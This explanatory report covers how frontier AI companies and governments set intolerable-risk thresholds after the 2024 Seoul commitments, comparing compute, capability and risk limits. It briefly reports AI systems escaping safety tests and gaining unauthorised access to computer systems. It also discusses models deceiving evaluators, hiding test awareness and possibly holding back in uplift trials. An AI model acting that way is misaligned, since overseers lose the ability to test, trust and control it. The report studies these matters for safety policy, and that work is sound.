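# Thresholds for intolerable risk from frontier AI after the 2024 Seoul commitments

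## What did AI companies promise at Seoul about intolerable risk?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, which co-hosted the summit, secured them. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy explaining how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most advanced models. The framework had to name thresholds beyond which the company would consider a risk intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risk below those thresholds.

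"Frontier AI" here means highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so what qualifies changes as the field advances. The commitments do not define risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines it as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, as is common in risk management. An extremely unlikely but very severe harm can therefore carry the same level of risk as a probable but moderate one.

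Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024, before the Seoul summit. Seoul was the second in a series of summits that the UK began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, companies that had no such framework committed to publishing one by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

### Who signed

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen original signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. On 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit, MLex (2025) reported that four more companies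 had joined: the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The commitments are explicitly voluntary, and their supporters did not claim otherwise. In the UK government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

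### The promise, paragraph by paragraph

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. The first five deal with risk and thresholds.

Under Paragraph I, companies are to assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, the setting in which they develop and deploy it, how well their mitigations work and, again as appropriate, the results of outside evaluations. The qualifier matters most for training, because a company that tests only a finished model can no longer keep a promise not to develop it.

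Paragraph II requires companies to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They must check whether a model has breached a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. They should define the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and in line with any relevant international agreements those governments have joined. They must also explain how they decided on the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk, which makes the thresholds easier for outsiders to examine.

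Under Paragraph III, a company must say how it will identify and implement the measures that keep risk within its thresholds. These include changes to a system's behaviour, such as training it to refuse certain requests, and strong security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, so a safeguard that works well on the company's own servers may do little after a theft.

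In paragraph IV, companies commit to explicit processes for a model whose risks meet or exceed a threshold. They will continue to develop and deploy it only if "they assess" that the risks left after mitigation would remain under the thresholds. In an extreme case, where no mitigation can bring the risks down that far, they will not develop or deploy the model at all. This last promise drew most of the attention in 2024.

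In Paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to assess risks, define thresholds and judge whether mitigations are adequate, and to take account of emerging standards and science.

Whether a company may go ahead with a model depends on residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigations are in place. Suppose tests show that a new model can guide a person with little training through the production of a dangerous pathogen. The company may still release it under the commitments if blocking such requests, limiting access and tightening security around the weights bring the risk below its threshold. The company therefore has to judge both how dangerous the model would be without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold. If it overestimates the safeguards, it can release a model that poses an intolerable risk while believing that it has complied.

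### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A footnote lets companies define thresholds using model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment context, or other relevant factors. A threshold based on deployment context, for example, might let a few vetted laboratories use a model but rule out making it available for anyone to download. The footnote adds one condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A promise never to release a dangerous model would fail that condition if it didn't define "dangerous", because nobody could tell whether the company had broken it.

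Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold in AI policy, and the threat of a biological weapon shows how they differ.

A compute threshold is a limit stated as the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The US executive order on AI in force in 2024 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. For the biological threat, a compute threshold might require a developer to test every model above 10²⁶ operations for dangerous knowledge of pathogens. The threshold would only identify models large enough to be worth examining, since the number is not based on biology.

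A capability threshold specifies what a model must be able to do to trigger extra safety measures. Here the threshold might be the ability to give a malicious person usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for this, for instance by asking the model questions and having specialists grade the answers, but someone still has to decide how good the instructions must be to meet the threshold.

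A risk threshold is a limit stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that, by releasing a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor uses the system's instructions to acquire a biological weapon. If the company used that figure as a threshold, it would not release a system with a larger estimated increase. This threshold reflects severity through the choice of event. A fuller version would specify the number of deaths that might follow, which is harder to estimate but closer to what people care about.

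The GovAI paper ranks the three measures by how directly they track harm. Training compute is the easiest to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts, but it is only a proxy for capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk. Capabilities are harder to measure than compute and a better indicator of danger, but they don't account for how many people want to misuse a model, how competent those people are, or how well society has prepared. Risk is what matters in itself, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. The paper therefore advises companies to define risk thresholds but, for now, to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds.

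The promise to keep risk "below the thresholds" suits limits on estimated risk better than limits on capability. A filter can bring estimated risk back under a limit by reducing the chance that someone does harm with a model, but it does not remove the model's underlying ability. A model that has crossed a capability threshold therefore usually stays across it, however good the filter is. For a company that uses capability thresholds, the promise has to mean, less literally, that the company will add whatever safeguards it has judged sufficient for a model with that ability. The footnote allows both readings. A reader comparing two frameworks has to check which one each company has adopted, because "the model exceeded our threshold" may mean an intolerable danger in one and a routine trigger for more security in the other.

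### What the text leaves open

The commitments don't set a level for any threshold. They leave "severe", "intolerable" and "adequately" undefined and give no figures for deaths, economic damage or probability. Each company defines the terms and sets the limits itself. Two developers could therefore release equally dangerous models, and only the one with the stricter limit would have broken its promise. The commitments also don't require thresholds to be compatible, although Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said in the UK government's announcement that they "need to be interoperable" across companies and countries.

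The company also judges its own compliance. Paragraph IV depends on what "they assess", where "they" are the signatories. Under paragraph VIII, companies commit to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing risks and adherence, so a company could comply by saying that none do. Under paragraph VII, companies commit to public transparency, except for information that would increase risk or whose commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the benefit of publishing it. They should still share such details with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate.

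The commitments set no penalty for a breach and no procedure for establishing that one has occurred. The opening of the document also allows signatories' approaches to "evolve", provided they announce the changes and give reasons. Some freedom of this kind was hard to avoid in 2024, when methods for measuring these risks were new and a limit fixed too early might have been badly wrong. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model, the firmest in the commitments, depends on thresholds that the companies can change. A company whose model is nearing a threshold could raise it and would only have to explain the change publicly.

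### The governments' own pledge

Thresholds agreed by governments could have filled part of this gap, and governments said they would work on them. On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks.

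The ministers described the dangers more specifically than the companies did. One was a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

The countries were vaguer about what they would deliver. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said they had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The statement itself includes only an "ambition" to develop proposals for consideration before the French summit, and Computer Weekly, in *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, said it "lacked specificity". Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said companies would set the thresholds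 beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out where risks become severe. Even if the governments had succeeded, companies would still have decided which severe risks were intolerable. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement.

The Paris summit did not produce the proposals. A draft of its statement dated 30 January 2025, which Transformer published in *Leaked*, commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but it did not mention thresholds or offer a plan for developing them. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened it to cover investment and economic opportunity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had cut out the discussion of risk rather than just playing it down. Discussion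 of companies' safety frameworks, which were due by the Seoul deadline, took place in hastily arranged sessions in hotels around the city. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the final statement, the UK partly because it thought the statement lacked enough practical clarity on global governance.

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further from the Seoul commitments. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that 88 countries and international organisations adopted a non-binding declaration, this time including both the United States and China. The declaration's passage on security, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Michael Kratsios of the White House told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Companies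 made two new voluntary commitments, to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in under-represented languages. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, found no overt mention in these commitments of the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate action on AI risks.

Governments returned to the question of thresholds in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems had escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. They also asked United Nations members to consider a new body whose duties would include convening states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026)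 noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. On 9 November, the UK, France and Japan joined six other states in signing the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. Nine companies also signed, five of which had made the Seoul commitments (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI). The signatories cite those commitments as groundwork and promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, but they set no thresholds.

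## Should thresholds be stated as capabilities or as levels of risk?

The Seoul commitments let each company choose what its thresholds measure, and most have chosen capabilities. Koessler and colleagues, writing a month after the summit, accepted that choice for the time being but considered it incomplete. A capability threshold doesn't specify how much harm the company is prepared to risk, so a reader can't tell from the threshold alone whether it is strict or lax. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies first write down how much risk they would accept, then use that to help set their capability thresholds.

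### Direct and indirect use

Other industries mostly use risk thresholds directly. An operator estimates the risk of an activity and compares it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the operator adds safety measures and estimates again. An AI company could do the same before a large training run or a release. Many industries set two limits. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce it. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

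To use a risk threshold indirectly, a company first sets the threshold, then builds a risk model that maps the steps from an AI system's capabilities and other causes to a harm. It uses the model to find the capability threshold, which is the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold, and to identify the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. Evaluators can then test each new system against the capability threshold, so the company doesn't need a new estimate of deaths for every release. Nuclear regulators in the United States similarly use general safety goals to judge whether power plants need new requirements.

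An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a company will accept at most 10 extra expected deaths a year from biological attacks that its model assists. Its experts think that attackers make 2 attempts a year and that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. The calculation is:

extra expected deaths = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × deaths per success

With these figures, 10 = 2 × rise × 1,000, so the model could raise the chance of success by at most 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. The company would set its capability threshold at the amount of help that produces this rise, which it would need to estimate through trials with human participants or expert judgement.

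The result depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If there could be anywhere from 0.2 to 20 attempts a year, the permitted rise in the success rate runs from 5 percentage points down to 0.05. The company could release a model that gives attackers substantial help if there are 0.2 attempts a year, but almost any measurable help would be too much if there are 20. The example also assumes that the model doesn't affect how many people try. If attackers without the model succeed 1% of the time, their 2 attempts a year already cause 20 expected deaths. A model that led to one more attempt a year would use up the whole allowance of 10 deaths, even if it improved nobody's chances of success.

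Because estimates vary this much, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not yet determine them. A company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests with outside evaluators. It could also keep a capability threshold that looked too loose given the estimates, if the capability brought large benefits or the company had good reason to distrust the estimates. This flexibility is sensible when the permitted rise can vary a hundredfold, but a company that may set its limit aside whenever it distrusts an estimate can usually find a reason to do so.

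### The arguments for and against risk thresholds

The main advantage of a risk threshold is that it directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. This includes harm to the public, which an AI company has the least incentive to count because it profits from a release while the public bears much of the danger. A capability threshold is only a proxy for harm, so it can restrict an ability that turns out to do little harm. A risk threshold has these advantages only if the estimates of likelihood and severity are roughly right.

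Risk thresholds also let a company compare different dangers in a common unit. A company that sets its capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately may unknowingly tolerate far more expected deaths from one than from the other. As Koessler and colleagues concede, the company could correct this without a threshold by estimating both risks and dividing its safety budget accordingly. But a threshold attaches a consequence to the estimate, which managers could otherwise commission, read and then ignore. This argument is stronger for a binding limit than for one that only informs the decision.

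A company with a finished model and waiting customers has strong reasons to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. A limit set beforehand makes that harder, but the same pressure may then bias the company's estimate of the risk.

The last argument for risk thresholds is that a regulator that limits risk doesn't have to guess which safeguards will work best in a few years' time, and companies have a reason to invent cheaper and better ones. But the regulator has to check each company's risk estimates case by case and may need to produce its own.

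The most serious of the four objections is that risk estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimators depend on modelling and expert opinion, which are weakest for the rare, very severe events that matter most here. Scientists also have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on how many people want to carry out an attack and how capable they are. Koessler and colleagues reply that better methods and records of near misses and small-scale harm would help, and that companies should rely on estimates only as far as their reliability warrants.

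The incentive to estimate low is harder to deal with. In the invented example, an assessor who assumed 0.2 attempts a year instead of 20 would loosen the limit a hundredfold, and nobody could prove the assumption wrong. The GovAI paper suggests that regulators verify the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and divide the work among them. One assessor might judge how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing the pathogen, so that neither could control the overall estimate. This would make manipulation harder, but the number of attempts would still be uncertain, and a company's assessors know less about it than a government does.

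Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to foresee every consequence or be held responsible for it. According to the paper, courts face the same difficulty, and they don't hold people liable for everything they help to cause. A regulator could likewise specify which harms count. The case for including a harm is strongest when a single event could do enormous damage and there is no intermediary company between the developer and the victims.

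The remaining objection is that setting a risk threshold requires moral judgments about how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the evidence is thin, and people will disagree about these. But companies already make these judgments, without stating them, whenever they release a model. This persuades me that the judgments are unavoidable, but it leaves open who should make them.

### Limits in other industries

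Regulators elsewhere have been willing to put such choices into figures. Koessler and colleagues collected these examples:

| Regulator | Event | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Aviation Administration | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | No separate limit given |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in 1 million per plant-year |
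| UK Health and Safety Commission, for transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Swiss Federal Office for the Environment, for fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

The aviation limit allows one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The last two rows both concern an accident that kills 1,000 people, but the Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones, which is a problem for anyone hoping to borrow a number. Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have weighed costs against benefits systematically. International shipping regulators are an exception. They took the ratio of benefit to risk that society accepts in aviation and measured the benefits by company revenue. Revenue would be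 a poor measure for AI, since it leaves out much of the value of a scientific advance.

Numbers also matter less in practice than the table suggests. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the UK's nuclear regulator relies mainly on the ALARP principle, which requires operators to show, plant by plant, that reducing the risk further would be disproportionately expensive.

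In February 2025, at the Paris summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brought people from the nuclear and aviation industries together with AI developers and researchers to discuss the comparison. Their account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, warns readers to "beware the analogy" because frontier AI is new and keeps changing, there are few past incidents to count, and a general-purpose system can cause harm in many more ways than a reactor can. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair answer on novelty, but it doesn't address the wider range of harms a general-purpose system can cause. Participants also worried that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it.

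### The Frontier Model Forum's position

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its February 2025 brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describes thresholds as limits, set in advance, that show when a model needs closer inspection or stronger safeguards. The Forum argues that without them, companies would decide on safety measures ad hoc and find it harder to weigh benefits against risks.

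The Forum's brief compares four kinds of threshold. The Forum judges compute, risk and capability thresholds on much the same grounds as the GovAI paper, and prefers capability thresholds as an "effective compromise" between the other two. It acknowledges that these can fail to account for how people will use a system after release. The fourth kind, which Meta had just adopted, starts from outcomes. Meta lists the catastrophes it wants to prevent and the scenarios that could lead to them, then tests whether its model would uniquely enable any of those scenarios. The Forum also considers this approach promising.

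The Forum and GovAI largely agree on what companies should do now, except on whether to write down an acceptable level of risk. GovAI wants companies to do so at once, while the Forum's brief leaves risk thresholds for "if and when" robust methods exist.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) makes the difference between capability and risk thresholds harder to maintain. It describes two thresholds that companies apply in sequence. The first, an "enabling capability" threshold, identifies an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company added no safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the company applies the second to decide whether the model, with its safeguards, is acceptable to deploy or train further. This is a judgement about residual risk, based on the model's abilities, the expected strength of the safeguards and society's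 resilience, and the company makes it without a stated number. The company also has to choose what to compare the risk with, such as a fixed year or the models already available.

The report gives further reasons for caution about borrowing from other industries. Aviation rules mainly guard against accidental failure, whereas AI companies worry more about deliberate misuse. Attackers can adapt to safeguards, so past failure rates would be a weaker guide in AI than in aviation, even if AI companies had them.

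Other experts were less sure that capabilities are easier to measure than risk. In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They were about equally concerned that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that the limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check (1.21). They were more concerned that companies would play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44).

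Survey respondents agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment (1.22) and were evenly balanced on whether a breach should automatically block a release (0.00). This is close to GovAI's position. GovAI's preferred use of risk thresholds, to help set capability thresholds, got only mild support (0.56). On a similar statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, private-sector respondents averaged −0.08 and everyone else 0.70. The survey is weaker evidence on whether thresholds are a good idea, because it didn't include a direct question about that. Its lead author also co-wrote the GovAI paper.

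### Has risk estimation become reliable enough?

GovAI advised giving risk thresholds a larger role if risk estimates became more reliable. The most detailed work since then comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get from a test score to an estimate of harm. Researchers choose a set of scenarios. For each one, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a success, assuming the attackers don't use AI. Experts then judge how a model with a given benchmark score would change each figure, and a computer simulation combines these estimates. The result is a range of expected annual damage that a company or regulator could compare with a limit.

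A company that sets thresholds by capabilities alone, without estimating risk, can't tell how much a safeguard has reduced the risk, so it can't show that the safeguard is sufficient. It may also miss abilities that are tolerable separately but dangerous in combination. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), many company thresholds have a more basic gap because they don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert.

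SaferAI's own trial shows that the estimates still need much improvement. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine security experts made estimates for one of them, and language models simulating experts produced estimates at larger scale. The human experts disagreed much less about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers and attempts, which moved the limit a hundredfold in the invented example. The language models predicted a lower total risk than the people did, which matters because they are also the cheaper source. A single risk model can take scarce specialists up to a month of part-time work. There is little data to check the results against, and the method probably underestimates risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage.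 Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

Work from 2026 gives no reason to disagree with them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still describes risk modelling for frontier AI as "nascent". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., July 2026) calculates expected harm from cyberattacks using illustrative inputs, but finds the evidence on biological weapons too weak to support a numerical estimate.

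GovAI's advice therefore still holds, most clearly for biological weapons. For cyberattacks, estimators can at least start from records of past losses, and rough estimates can already show which safeguards matter most and where experts disagree. Unreliable estimates are a poor reason to leave the limit unstated, because a company can say what risk it would accept before it can measure that risk well, and it can allow for error by acting before its estimate reaches the limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for such a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues say companies often omit it.

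### Who should set the limit?

Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the acceptable level of risk, because the danger falls on people outside the company, and companies to do so only if regulators don't. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly set this level in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and firms have to prove that they meet it.

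Of the survey's 98 statements, respondents most strongly rejected the one saying that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They also rejected having companies set them now and governments later (−1.03), and leaned against governments acting alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and the people affected (1.08). The Frontier Model Forum itself accepts that the trade-off between risk and benefit calls for public debate and should reflect collective priorities.

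Companies' knowledge of their models is a reason to involve them in estimating risk. It is also the best argument for letting them set the limit, but testing a model doesn't show a developer how many expected deaths are tolerable, and governments know more than companies about likely attackers. Estimating the risk can be separated from setting the limit, as in aviation, where manufacturers analyse their aircraft against a limit the regulator has chosen.

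American states have taken a small step in this direction. According to Anterola and colleagues' summary, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but sets no maximum probability, so companies still have to decide what probability is acceptable.

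## What would an intolerable-risk threshold look like in numbers?

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2025), proposes numerical limits that a company could compare directly with its test results. Its definition of intolerable risk includes inequality, economic loss, unwelcome changes in social values, and severe harm to public safety and human rights. The cause may be deliberate misuse, a system failure or an unintended chain of events.

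The paper applies this definition to eight categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; model autonomy, meaning the loss of human oversight; persuasion and manipulation; deception; toxic content, including child sexual abuse material; discrimination; and socioeconomic disruption. Most of the thresholds are in words. For example, a model crosses the socioeconomic threshold if it can displace so many jobs, with no measures such as a basic income in place, that large groups of people have no means to live. No developer could test for that before release, because the outcome depends on what governments do. The paper works out numerical limits only for weapons and deception.

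Because data are scarce, Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They would set the limit at a "substantial" increase in danger, which is above "detectable" but below "severe". For weapons, a severe increase would raise a non-expert to the level of an expert. A limit below that level leaves a margin for tests that miss some of a model's abilities and for safeguards that fail. They would not set the limit as low as "detectable" because that would penalise developers for building sensitive tests.

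### Limits for weapons and deception

The weapons limits depend on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's performance at a harmful task. In a typical study, one group plans an attack using only the internet, another uses the internet and the model, and experts grade the plans. A model poses an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points, or a plan's accuracy or completeness by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale. In a study that compares novices with experts, a model crosses the limit if it closes at least half the gap between them and raises the novices' score by at least 10 points. For example, if novices score 20 and experts 60, a model that raises the novices' score to 40 crosses the limit.

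The 25-point figure roughly matches a warning line that Anthropic had used in its own tests. Raman and colleagues call the figure provisional and do not derive it from an estimate of harm.

Whether a model stays under the limit can depend on which statistic the company uses. Suppose a study finds an average uplift of 18 points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 30. The model passes if the company compares the average with the 25-point limit, but fails if it uses the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues mention both tests and say that an interval overlapping the limit should lead to a larger study. If the average stayed at 18, the company would need about three times as many participants to bring the upper end below 25. A company that uses the average has little reason to pay for the larger study.

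A limit in percentage points can also miss large relative increases in small probabilities. If a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 6%, the rise is only 5 points, but successful attacks become six times as common. In the earlier invented example, with 2 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, those 5 points would mean 100 extra expected deaths a year, ten times what the company was willing to accept. A rise just under 25 points would mean almost 500. The weapons limits don't account for the number of attempts or the harm of a success, so the same 25 points could be tolerable for one weapon and catastrophic for another.

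These thresholds can also be too strict, because a model crosses them if it helps enough with any one stage of an attack. Suppose a model raises the chance of completing the planning stage from 60% to 90%, while the remaining stages together succeed 1% of the time. The attacker's overall chance of success rises only from 0.6% to 0.9%.

Raman and colleagues are confident of a qualitative threshold for deception: a model must not be able to deceive its evaluators substantially and persistently about its capabilities or safety. Such a model could hide its knowledge of weapons during testing and reveal it after release. Because methods for detecting deception directly are immature, they propose measuring evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Under their proposal, a model crosses the limit if it identifies its situation correctly at least 60% of the time, unless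 there is strong evidence that its aims match its developer's. The developer should stop scaling up a model that crosses this limit.

Guessing would give 50% only if half the examples were tests. If 80% were tests, a model could score 80% by always answering "test". With a sample of 100, 60 correct answers are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Raman and colleagues have less confidence in this number, and they raise a more serious problem. A model could conceal its awareness by answering at random, which would give a score of 50% however capable it became. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a high one is still a useful warning.

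### Which limits have models crossed?

Results published up to April 2026 are hard to compare with the weapons limits. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, multiplied scores for laboratory protocols by 1.82, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, multiplied them by 1.97. These are ratios, whereas the Berkeley limit is a difference. A ratio of 1.97 amounts to 25 points only if people without the model scored at least 26 out of 100. If they scored 10, the gain would be less than 10 points. Anterola and colleagues do not give the starting scores, so the ratios cannot show whether either model crossed the limit. They also note that the trials were small and came without confidence intervals.

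Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that April, no plan was both much improved by the model's help and likely to succeed.

Models have done much better on tests of knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 52% in April 2026, against about 22% for human experts. If novices working without the model score no higher than experts, a novice who copied its answers would gain at least 30 points. Since a gain at one stage of an attack is enough to cross the limit, a strict reader of the Berkeley recommendations could conclude that GPT-5.5 had crossed it. I think that conclusion goes too far, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from producing a workable plan, and the evidence on complete plans is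 much weaker.

The same evidence doesn't show whether models have exceeded the 60% limit. Anterola and colleagues say that companies note growing evaluation awareness in recent system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Anterola and colleagues give no accuracy rate to compare with 60%, but they warn that this awareness could distort uplift trials. Opus 4.6 may have appeared less helpful because it recognised the trial and held back, rather than because it was less capable.

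### Benefits and safeguards

Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues would weigh benefits when setting the limit, so a technology with greater benefits could have a looser one. They think the common rule against counting benefits should apply only once the limit is set.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Both views allow a regulator to refuse exceptions once a limit is in place, and Raman and colleagues accept that regulators should weigh benefits against risks below the intolerable level. But someone still has to set that level. A limit of 25 points allows more danger than a limit of 5, and it is hard to justify choosing one over the other without considering how people would benefit from the models that only the stricter limit would rule out.

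The disagreement over safeguards matters more in practice. The Seoul commitments count safeguards when judging whether a model crosses a threshold. Raman and colleagues would leave them out of some thresholds, because users can get around nearly all of them with carefully worded prompts or remove them through further training. Suppose a model provides 40 points of uplift without its filters and 5 with them. Its developer could release it under the Seoul approach, but the model would exceed a threshold that ignores safeguards.

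The Berkeley position is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can remove the filters, and the developer cannot monitor use or withdraw the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, repair a filter and cut off access, so it makes more sense to measure how much protection these safeguards provide than to assume that they provide none. Raman and colleagues limit their claim to the safeguards available when they wrote, and the studies they cite for it date from 2022 to 2024.

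### Compared with what?

An uplift figure depends on what the people without the model are allowed to use. For novices, Raman and colleagues consider an internet search a reasonable comparison. For skilled attackers, they suggest adding specialist textbooks and technical documents that are not freely available online. These choices set the baseline for measuring marginal risk, the risk that a model adds.

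Koessler and colleagues prefer to use marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, but want companies to state it in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. They leave open whether the baseline should include existing AI models, and whether it should include a company's own models or only those of its competitors.

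The answer can determine whether any model ever exceeds the limit. Suppose attackers succeed 1% of the time without AI, and each new model raises their success rate by 4 percentage points over the best rival model. After seven releases, attackers succeed 29% of the time. Each model added only 4 points over its best rival, but together the seven added 28, which is more than the Berkeley limit allows.

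Comparing a model with its rivals can be reasonable, since withholding it may prevent very little harm if an equally capable model is already free to download. The argument is weaker when the rival's model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer could still withdraw it. Raman and colleagues oppose justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with existing models, because the release cannot be reversed. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the models their competitors are expected to release, each might act recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

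According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, most company frameworks compare new models with the best existing ones, which can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. A company can use that comparison to estimate how much one release will change the risk, but to limit the total increase, it also needs a fixed baseline without AI.

### Limits on expected harm

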